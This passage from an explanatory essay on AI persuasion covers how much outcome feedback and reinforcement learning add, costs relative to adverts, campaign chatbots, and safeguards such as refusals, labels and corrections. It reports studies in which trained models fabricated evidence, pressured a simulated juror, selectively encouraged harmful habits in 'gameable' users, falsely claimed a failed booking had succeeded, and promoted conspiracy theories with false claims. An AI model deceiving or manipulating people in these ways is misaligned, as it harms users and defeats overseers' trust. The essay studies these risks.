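The same formula applies to a broadcaster's split test. Suppose a campaign writes 12 adverts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and shows each to 1,000 people whose ratings have an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error for each advert is 15 / √1000 ≈ 0.47 points, so the correlation between measured and true effects is 1 / √(1 + 0.47²) ≈ 0.9.

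Choosing the winning advert then gains about 1.5 points, three times as much as one choice by the reward model in the example above. The campaign does better because it has measured the effects of its adverts, while the reward model has to predict the effects of replies nobody has seen. Real adverts probably vary by less than 1 point, though, given that a presidential campaign advert had an average effect of only 1.2 points. The campaign also chooses only once, not at every turn as the reward model does.

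Learning what works on one person from their ratings alone would take much longer. Suppose an AI has eight ways of arguing whose effects on this person vary by 1 point, while the person's ratings vary by 5 points from day to day for unrelated reasons. After one conversation using each, picking the one that seemed to work best would gain about 0.3 points. After ten conversations using each, 80 in total, the gain would be about 0.8 points.

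It should be more useful for the AI to remember what a person said than how their ratings moved. If someone says they trust only doctors, the AI can drop dozens of arguments without trying them. But the person also remembers what the AI said. In the quiz experiment, when Claude argued for a wrong answer and people stayed confident of the right one, it lost influence over them. Someone who talks with a chatbot every day has many more chances to catch it lying than someone who talks with it once in a survey.

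### Every method at once

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of model, instructions, tailoring and training. They used a statistical model to predict the average effect of each combination that had occurred in the experiments, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They did not test the best combination on a separate group of people.

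In the claim-heavy conversations, 30 percent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. These conversations had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the policy, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

Outcome feedback probably contributed little to the 15.9-point effect. GPT-4.5 had an effect of 15.5 points when told to concentrate on facts, even though only about half of those conversations used the reward model and about half used tailoring. The 15.9-point estimate, based on 500 conversations, is also uncertain by roughly 1.5 points either way. A campaign could get most of the benefit by choosing a strong model and giving it a one-paragraph instruction.

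### Rewarding belief change directly

The reward model chose between replies an AI would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the AI itself. The AI tries many replies, receives a score for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so it could learn tactics it would hardly ever have used before.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this on criminal trials from the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. A small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to argue for conviction. After each message, the juror gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far this probability rose, with a small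 bonus for correct formatting.

Qwen3-4B raised the probability for a stubborn juror, who started at 10 percent, by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after it. The trained model made up more than six claims per trial, up from about one. It also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror. False information appeared in 73 percent of the trained model's trials with a neutral juror and nearly all of those with a stubborn one. After training, the model also made up more when it played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, although it had not trained on either task.

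To find out what the training had rewarded, the researchers compared 42 tactics across 8,800 conversations, adjusting for how strong each case was. Making things up and some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were among those most closely linked to larger changes in belief. A reward for belief change alone doesn't distinguish between the two, so the model can use whichever works unless the developers also reward honesty or penalise fabrication.

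Some of the inventions were unintentional. Wei, Desai and colleagues showed the models claims they had made up and asked whether the evidence supported them. Later versions made more obvious inventions but were worse at recognising the same false claims, especially when answering as the prosecutor. Training therefore seems to have weakened the models' grasp of the evidence, as well as making them more willing to go beyond it.

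A final score doesn't show which message made the difference. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore rewarded a persuader after every turn. They made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the simulated listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The reward was the change in how likely the listener was to answer yes. The trained persuader won full agreement in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version trained without these extra rewards. Outright refusals were similarly rare for all the persuaders, so the gain came mainly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a clear decision.

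### Manipulating only the people it works on

Training on many people's reactions can also produce an AI that treats individuals very differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the AI acted as a therapist. Some users, whom the researchers called gameable, approved when it encouraged habits such as drug use, while the others approved of sound advice.

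Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target these users when the researchers no longer described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

This happened because the model was rewarded for users' approval. Giving everyone good advice would lose the approval of 2 percent of users, and giving everyone harmful advice would lose that of the other 98 percent, so only a model that told the two groups apart could please them all. In the experiments on tailoring, by contrast, the same arguments seemed to work best on most people, so an AI gained little by treating them differently. Outcome feedback should therefore lead an AI to treat people more individually when they differ sharply in what they respond to, as they might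 with conspiracy theories or romance scams.

Selective manipulation is also hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Safety examples did little to help in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In another setting, the AI learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the AI stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

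This experiment rewarded the AI for winning users' approval, not for changing their beliefs. When simulated users asked political questions, the AI learned to agree with whatever they already thought, however extreme. Such an AI would be of little use to a propagandist who wanted to change people's minds, but it could help keep supporters loyal.

### What simulated listeners leave unproved

The simulated jurors were far easier to persuade than people. Even before training, Qwen3-8B moved the stubborn juror by 37 points with three messages, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, moved British participants by 6 points in a whole conversation. Part of this difference is reasonable, since a juror hearing the evidence in an unfamiliar case should move further than a voter who has heard about immigration for years. But the trained prosecutor also used the phrase "I urge you to update your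 belief", which sounds like an appeal to a program that has to report a number and would probably put a human juror off.

Other simulated listeners behave oddly too. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a fundraising chatbot that re-estimated the donor's personality after every exchange. They report that this raised the chatbot's rewards, but a language model played the donors and other models predicted the rewards. In their example conversation, the chatbot asks how much the donor would like to give. The donor responds like a fundraiser, asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and explaining how many children it could feed. A chatbot trained on such donors may learn very little about how real donors respond.

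*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a more structured simulator. It breaks each message into separate points, updates the listener's beliefs according to the rules of probability, and then writes a reply. The same research found that AI changed opinions in a sample of 171 real people, in both text and spoken conversations. The decisive test of any simulator would be to train one AI on simulated listeners and see whether it persuades real people better than a copy without that training.

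The results about made-up claims are uncertain for a similar reason. In the *Science* experiments, telling an AI to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, and false claims worked no better than true ones. Made-up claims might therefore persuade real listeners less than they persuaded the simulated juror. Real listeners would seldom hold such claims against the AI, though, since people who talked with AI in the later experiments barely noticed how inaccurate it was. Training on real people would probably still produce more false claims, especially once the AI had run out of true ones, but we can't infer how many more from a simulated juror.

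Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no real users, and say that repeatedly releasing such a model to the public would be costly and might be unethical. They point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback had similar effects on real people in a lower-stakes setting. They also argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of users would reward harmful behaviour. This is plausible, but it remains to be shown that a model could identify those users from what they actually type, rather than from a background written for them by another AI.

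The main obstacle to training on people is that they can't be reset or copied, rather than the number of conversations needed. Liu and colleagues used about 14,400 simulated conversations, a quarter as many as the reward model learned from. But their method ran each scenario four times from the same starting point and compared the results, and it put three hidden questions to a copy of the simulated listener after every message. With real listeners, an operator would have to compare different people, whose opinions vary for many other reasons, and would need far more conversations to learn as much.

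A company with a popular chatbot has plenty of conversations to learn from, but its users don't rate their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after each one. The company can see whether they press the thumbs-up button, keep talking and come back the next day. People may do these things because the chatbot agrees with them. To learn what changes minds, the company would have to ask users what they believe or guess it from what they write.

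## From one conversation to a whole population

An AI influences only the people who talk with it, however well it learns from them. An advert that barely changes anyone's mind can reach ten million people in a week, so its total effect on a country may be larger than that of an AI that persuades each person more.

### Reach, effect and persistence

A rough measure of total influence multiplies three numbers:

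people reached × average effect × share of the effect that persists.

Suppose an advert reaches 10 million people and moves them by an average of 0.5 points, for a total of 5 million person-points. In the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, AI moved people by 12.9 points, so matching the advert would take about 388,000 conversations (5,000,000 / 12.9).

Both effects are uncertain. Half a point is less than half of what a presidential advert achieved in surveys, to allow for people who look away or leave the room. The true figure could be zero, as field experiments on general elections suggest, and then a single successful conversation would beat the advert. The 12.9 points come from paid listeners discussing British policies, and conversations about presidential candidates had a much smaller effect. The answer also depends on when we measure:

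| Assumption | Advert's total, in person-points | Effect per conversation | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 5 million | 12.9 points | 388,000 |
| A month later, if the advert keeps 50% and the conversation 36% (as GPT-4o's did) | 2.5 million | 4.6 | 538,000 |
| Many months later, if the advert keeps 5% and the conversation 15% | 250,000 | 1.9 | 129,000 |
| Immediately, for a presidential candidate | 5 million | 2.5 | 2 million |

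Willingness to talk matters even more than persistence. If a campaign invites the same 10 million people to chat, the conversations do better than the advert only if more than 3.9 percent accept (0.5 / 12.9). For a presidential candidate, the threshold is 20 percent.

Counting in person-points also makes one person who moves 50 points equal to a hundred people who each move half a point. That is reasonable for an election, where some of the hundred may be close to changing sides. But someone recruiting for a fraud or a violent group needs a large change in a few people, which half-point shifts can't provide, however many there are. Conversations suit that aim much better than adverts.

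### What it costs to change a mind

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimate the costs in this comparison. They divide persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to take part.

Chen and colleagues also began with the second step. In their first experiment, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher explain for three minutes why undocumented immigrants should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state, or discussed the issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the increase in support was 9.1 points for the chatbot and 8.7 for the teacher. Five weeks later, the effects were 5.2 and 4.9 points. It made no difference whether Claude called itself a human or an AI.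 A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign adverts on three issues, and the adverts did better by about 1.5 points.

This tie between chatbot and video probably no longer holds. The researchers had told Claude to listen, show compassion and build rapport, an approach much like the deep canvassing that worked worst in the British experiments. Claude wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about as many as the AI that beat the debaters wrote in one reply. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they outperformed campaign adverts.

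Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of changing one person's position by dividing the price of reaching one person by the share of people who change their position as a result. They advertised on Meta's platforms, first inviting people to chat with an AI and then offering $1 to do so. They also priced conversations on Prolific, and compared all three methods with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

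| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chat, after an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chat, after an offer of $1 on Meta | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chat on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports the immigration policy about a month later, which is easier to achieve than one more vote for a candidate.

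Chatbots look cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect outside the survey, while the video would keep only 1 percent, to allow for inattentive viewers. In the survey, the video's lasting effect was also about 5 percentage points. The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of that effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14 percent, and they used the lowest. They acknowledge that their assumption about the chatbot may be too generous, since people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

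If a fraction *d* of the advert's effect survives, its cost per persuaded voter is

$0.05 / (0.05 × *d*) = $1 / *d*.

An advert costs $100 per person persuaded if 1 percent of its effect survives, but about $7 at the experts' median of 14 percent. It becomes cheaper than every kind of chat once slightly more than 2 percent survives. The researchers also used campaign professionals' estimate of $50 per thousand views during the 2024 election, while Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. The comparison of $48 to $75 for a chat with $100 for an advert is therefore close to a best case for those chatbots. A current model might persuade more people per conversation, which would lower its cost, but it would have to be about seven times as effective as Claude was to match an advert at $7.

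Chen and colleagues conclude that adverts are much easier to scale up than chatbot conversations. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbot conversations with all of them would persuade only about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of $1 and 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, a rate of 0.9 percent. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. A month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

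The chatbot comes out ahead of YouTube in that last comparison, though it needs an audience three times as large. This is again because of the 1 percent assumption. With the experts' median instead, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 people, and the claim that adverts scale better would easily hold.

### Scarce attention and rival messages

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli makes the same point about canvassers, who have to get a resident's attention before the door closes. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the largest experiments on AI persuasion, says it is unclear whether people would voluntarily hold such long, information-heavy conversations.

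Political texts already compete with one another for attention. Stefanie Party of Cleveland told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that she sometimes gets up to five a day and that they make her "super, super annoyed". She can't tell who sends them, and said that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she wouldn't know who was behind it.

People also choose whom to talk to, and those who agree to talk may be the least useful to a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the experiments against human persuaders, 48 percent of listeners who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. Outside an experiment, a candidate's opponents are probably the quickest to delete a text message from the candidate. If mostly supporters reply, the average effect will be well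 below 12.9 points because they already agree.

Rival messages also reduce a campaign's effect. If one side holds 388,000 conversations and the other holds 300,000 equally persuasive ones with similar people, the first side gains only what 88,000 unopposed conversations would give it. These conversations also compete with everything else people hear. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI in the 2024 elections, and that the large effects people had predicted did not appear.

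Competition offers less protection when only one side has a strong AI, or when the two sides reach different people. It also works poorly against a lie that the other side never hears about.

### People who already talk to chatbots

Getting people's attention is a much smaller problem for a chatbot they already use. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Nobody paid him, and he talked for far longer than the 14 minutes typical of the experiments.

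Johnson is still in a minority. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026), 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In Britain, 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

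Eight percent of American adults is about 21 million people, more than fifty times the 388,000 conversations in the illustration. Whoever controls a popular chatbot therefore has an audience that an outside propagandist would struggle to assemble. For now this is only a potential audience for propaganda, because most of these people are asking for help and the chatbot isn't trying to win them over to one side. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote.

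Chatbots can also mislead voters when no propagandist is involved. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have given wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates. Rafael Batista, a researcher who spoke to NPR, worries that they select information that supports a user's existing leanings, so that people become more confident without learning much. This would strengthen people's opinions more than it would change them.

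### Cheaper labour and repeated conversations

AI also removes most of the labour cost of a conversation. The professional canvassers in the British experiments earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, while Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation to run the AI. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that this will let campaigns with little money offer personal contact that once required a large staff.

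This saving matters when the AI replaces a canvasser, but not when it replaces an advert. In the unpaid Meta campaign, each conversation cost $3.68. Running the AI accounted for five cents of that and the rest went on finding someone willing to talk, so even a free AI would have reduced the total by little more than 1 percent.

The experiments measured a single conversation, but a chatbot can also return to a subject. The formula for repeated adverts gives a rough estimate of the gain. GPT-4o's conversation had an effect of 8.8 points, of which 36 percent remained after a month. If the conversation were repeated every month and worked equally well each time, its effect would level off at 8.8 / (1 − 0.36), or about 14 points. GPT-4o's 200-word message had an effect of 6.1 points, and half of that remained after a month, so monthly repetition would bring it to about 12. Repetition would therefore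 increase the effect of both methods but narrow the conversation's lead.

A chatbot could do better than this if people came to trust it. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users form attachments to them, but note that keeping people engaged long enough for this to happen would cost a propagandist more.

### Lies that opponents never hear

When a campaign broadcasts a false story, its opponents and journalists also hear it and can answer it, and the campaign may face consequences for telling it. If an AI tells the same story in 388,000 private chats, there may be no public copy to answer, and each person may have heard a different version.

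Secrecy is hard to maintain at that scale, though. Suppose only one listener in 100,000 publishes a screenshot. The chance that at least one of 388,000 does so is

1 − 0.99999³⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

A screenshot of one conversation could expose a personalised campaign, but it wouldn't show what the AI had told other people. A fact-checker could correct the claim in the published screenshot and miss most of the other false claims.

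An ordinary campaign has more to lose from a chatbot that says something offensive than a covert foreign operation, which has no reputation to protect. Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides texting tools to progressive groups, told NPR that people can lead chatbots into saying horrific things, which is dangerous when the chatbot speaks in a candidate's voice.

Privacy also hinders the propagandist by limiting how far a lie spreads. A lie told in a private conversation stays with the listener unless they pass it on, which people in the conspiracy experiments were reluctant to do. When a lie is public, it can spread without further effort from the propagandist, and hearing it from several people makes it seem widely believed. Broadcasting is therefore better for making a story common knowledge, although private conversation is better for avoiding rebuttal.

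### Evidence from Reddit and influence operations

In the best-known attempt to test AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The study became public in 2025, and the researchers abandoned it after a backlash.

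According to Linch, the accounts in the Reddit experiment ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In a separate OpenAI test, in which contractors rated arguments like those posted there, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. Linch thinks the Reddit experiment was more realistic because it was unethical and its accounts lied, as people who use AI for harmful persuasion will.

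The false identities may have helped, but the two tests measured different things, so we can't infer how much they helped from the gap between the results. A percentile also shows only how the AI ranked against other users, not how far anyone's opinion moved. And people on this forum ask strangers to change their minds, so getting their attention was almost as easy as it is in a paid survey.

Known influence operations have had much less success. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

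This supports the point about attention, but it provides little evidence about private conversation, because these operations mostly produced public posts. The sample also leaves out operations that OpenAI failed to detect, which may include the most successful covert ones.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of American campaigns that used chatbots to text voters for the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly to ask what they cared about but sometimes to change their minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

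Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells such chatbots, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. That rate fits his other figures if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. Another campaign had a response rate of 1.7 percent, according to Tadepalli, though 10 to 20 percent of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

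These rates show how many people a campaign would have to approach to hold 388,000 conversations:

| Where the rate comes from | Share who talk | People to approach |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of $1 on Meta, at least two messages (Chen and colleagues) | 0.9% | 44 million |
| Vector Political's texts (NPR) | About 1% | 39 million |
| One campaign's texts, any reply (Tadepalli) | 1.7% | 23 million |
| Vector Political's texts, any reply (NPR) | 5–10% | 4 to 8 million |

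Only the last row is above 3.9 percent, the rate at which conversations would beat the advert, and it includes people who sent a single text, perhaps to ask the campaign to stop. The share of people who held a real conversation was about a quarter of that threshold.

Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion should have shown up in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90 percent of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversations, because the adverts were static messages and many other things can cause a four-point polling error. If 25,000 conversations each moved a voter by 2.5 points, the average across 100 million voters would change by less than a thousandth of a point, so the election results could not show whether the chatbots worked.

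A field trial could settle more, but the obvious design would need an enormous sample. A campaign would randomly choose which voters received an AI's texts and later survey everyone, including those who ignored them. If 1 percent of recipients talked to the AI and moved by 12.9 points, the average effect across all recipients would be 0.13 points, and detecting it would take about 210,000 survey responses in each group. A far easier design would wait until voters replied, then randomly assign them to an AI that argues for the candidate or one that only asks about their concerns. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would then take fewer than 600 people per group. Vector Political alone held enough conversations for that, provided a small share of the voters would answer a survey afterwards.

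### Broadcasts that start conversations

Campaigns can combine broadcast messages with AI conversations. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies. The Meta adverts in the study by Chen and colleagues worked similarly, showing everyone the same message and starting a conversation with the few who responded.

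If the mass message moves everyone by *a* points, and a share *p* of them go on to a conversation that moves them by a further *c* points, the average effect is

*a* + *pc*.

If the advert has a half-point effect, 1 percent of viewers respond, and each conversation adds 12.9 points, the average effect is 0.5 + 0.13 = 0.63 points, about a quarter more than the advert alone. Showing the advert to 10 million people at $50 per thousand views costs $500,000, while 100,000 conversations at five cents each cost $5,000. Even if the conversations had a fifth of the assumed effect, they would add 5 percent to the advert's effect for 1 percent of its cost.

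The calculation assumes that the advert persuades as well as before, although some of its time now goes on inviting people to chat. If the invitation reduced the advert's effect by more than about a quarter, the campaign would do better without the chatbot.

The combination can also help someone spreading a false story avoid correction. The public message can be harmless, such as an invitation to ask questions about a vaccine, while the chatbot makes the false claims only to people who accept. Journalists who examined the advert would find nothing to correct. They would have to talk to the chatbot, and it might not tell them what it had told other people.

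## What limits AI persuasion towards false beliefs

Journalists and opponents can't correct lies told in private conversations they never hear, so these conversations need other safeguards. Developers can build models that refuse to mislead, a second conversation can correct the first, and a label or checking tool can warn the listener. But someone has to choose to apply these safeguards, and if that choice is left to the campaign running the chatbot, they will stop careless campaigns but not dishonest ones.

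### Telling the model to use only true claims

In their third conspiracy experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues tested a very simple safeguard. They no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence, and they told it to be accurate as well as persuasive.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Allowed to invent evidence | Only accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
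| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the effect of promoting a theory by about 60 percent. It reduced the effect of debunking by about 15 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The two columns come from separate experiments, and participants in the second were about 11 years younger on average, but age made no reliable difference to how much people's beliefs changed.

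Two things weakened GPT-4o's promotion of the theory. In about 15 percent of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64 percent of its usual 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller overall effect largely to the conversations in which GPT-4o didn't comply. Judging by their numbers, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much, since they account for more than half of the total reduction in effect.

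The remaining effect probably comes from paltering, or misleading people with true statements. An AI could truthfully say that aircraft leave long-lasting trails, that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and that armies have run secret experiments on the public. None of this shows that aircraft are spraying chemicals to control behaviour, but together these facts may make the claim seem plausible to a listener. Even in the experiment where GPT-4o could invent evidence, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

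Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, because anyone who writes a chatbot's instructions can leave it out. The developer would have to build it into the model to stop someone determined to misuse the chatbot.

### Models that refuse

One model in the fourth experiment behaved as if its developer had done so. All four models ran with their usual safeguards and could invent evidence.

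| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when assigned to promote it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% of conversations | 3.6% | −14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and declined in another 15.6 percent. Among the three models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims but raised belief the most, so a model that makes fewer false claims is not necessarily less dangerous.

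Ordinary safeguards don't guarantee this behaviour. GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards tried to promote the theory 97 percent of the time, as often as FAR.AI's retrained version. The experiment tested only an open request to promote a conspiracy theory. Someone misusing the model could present the job as fiction, or ask for one misleading paragraph at a time, and we don't know how often GPT-5.2 would comply.

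Someone who wants to spread false claims can pick another model if one refuses, or retrain an open model to remove refusals. Refusals also offer no protection if the developer wants to mislead people.

### Correcting the listener afterwards

As a correction, people who had heard the case for a theory first read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim.

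In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving participants 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second, participants ended 3.2 points below their starting point. The participant who went from 49 to 99 percent sure about chemical spraying finished at 10 percent.

This is encouraging, but people who had heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 or 13 points below their starting level of belief. People who were misled and then corrected still believed more than those who heard only the debunking, by roughly 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. They may still have believed some of the first AI's false claims, or the second AI may have been less persuasive because it concentrated on those claims instead of making the whole case against the theory.

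The conditions also strongly favoured the correction. It came within minutes, before people could repeat the story to anyone, and it began with the source admitting it may have lied. That admission might have lowered belief without any rebuttal, but no group received only the admission or only the rebuttal. The researchers also did not ask people again weeks later. The experiments show that a belief a few minutes old is easy to reverse when the source admits it may have lied, but ordinary fact-checks work under much harder conditions.

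A company that hosts a chatbot could come closest to meeting these conditions, because it holds the transcripts and could contact the people a campaign had misled. If a propagandist runs an open model on their own computers, nobody else has the transcripts. Each new lie would also need its own correction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI that correct false beliefs don't make people lastingly better at telling true claims from false ones.

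### Labels

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The rule seems to make chatbots hardly any less persuasive, though it may be good for other reasons.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The label said that an expert AI or a human policy expert had written the message, and some people saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95 percent interval −1.7 to 2.0) and had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was. But the researchers had corrected any factual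 errors in the messages, so the experiment can't tell us whether a label helps people reject a false one.

Some earlier experiments found a penalty for arguments labelled as coming from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people rated arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human. These ratings can change without any change of opinion, and the human label may have raised ratings.

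In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) tested labels in live conversations. In the study, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies, which were chosen because people's views on them had shifted a lot in the *Science* experiments. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone.

| What people saw | Average change of opinion |
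|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label gave almost no one new information, since 98 or 99 percent of every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The fuller disclosure halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. People who saw this disclosure also rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

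The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including an order to hide its goal. The planned concealment may have put people off more than the attempt to persuade them. If so, full disclosure would reduce persuasion less when a campaign had not told its chatbot to hide anything. Repeating the experiment without the line about concealment would show how much that line mattered.

Weaker warnings seem to be less effective. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two shopping experiments with 2,012 people. One group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products, but the paper concludes that such measures appear insufficient.

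None of these disclosures distinguishes true claims from false ones. A health agency that admits it wants to persuade people to get vaccinated might also lose half of its persuasive effect. A liar can falsify the disclosure or omit it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Tools for checking answers

A checking tool can show people which answer is wrong, whereas a label is meant to make them suspicious in general. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested such tools with 477 people who thought they were trying out a health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People trusted the assistant more when its style was chattier.

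*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes four groups of chatbot users. One group saw a small icon warning that answers might be wrong, one had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, one could click the button if they wanted to, and one had no tool. The icon alone didn't help. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked the button, and trust fell only among people who clicked.

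People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, which would exaggerate the benefit of an optional button. The required button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to use it. An optional button may also miss the people who need it most. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, and that a warm tone made people agree more with wrong answers.

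A propagandist won't add a reliable fact-checking button to a chatbot built to mislead people, and might add a fake one. Someone else, such as the maker of the browser or phone, would have to provide the tool, and it would need to read people's private conversations. It would also struggle with paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because each claim would pass the check.

### Training a persuader to stay honest

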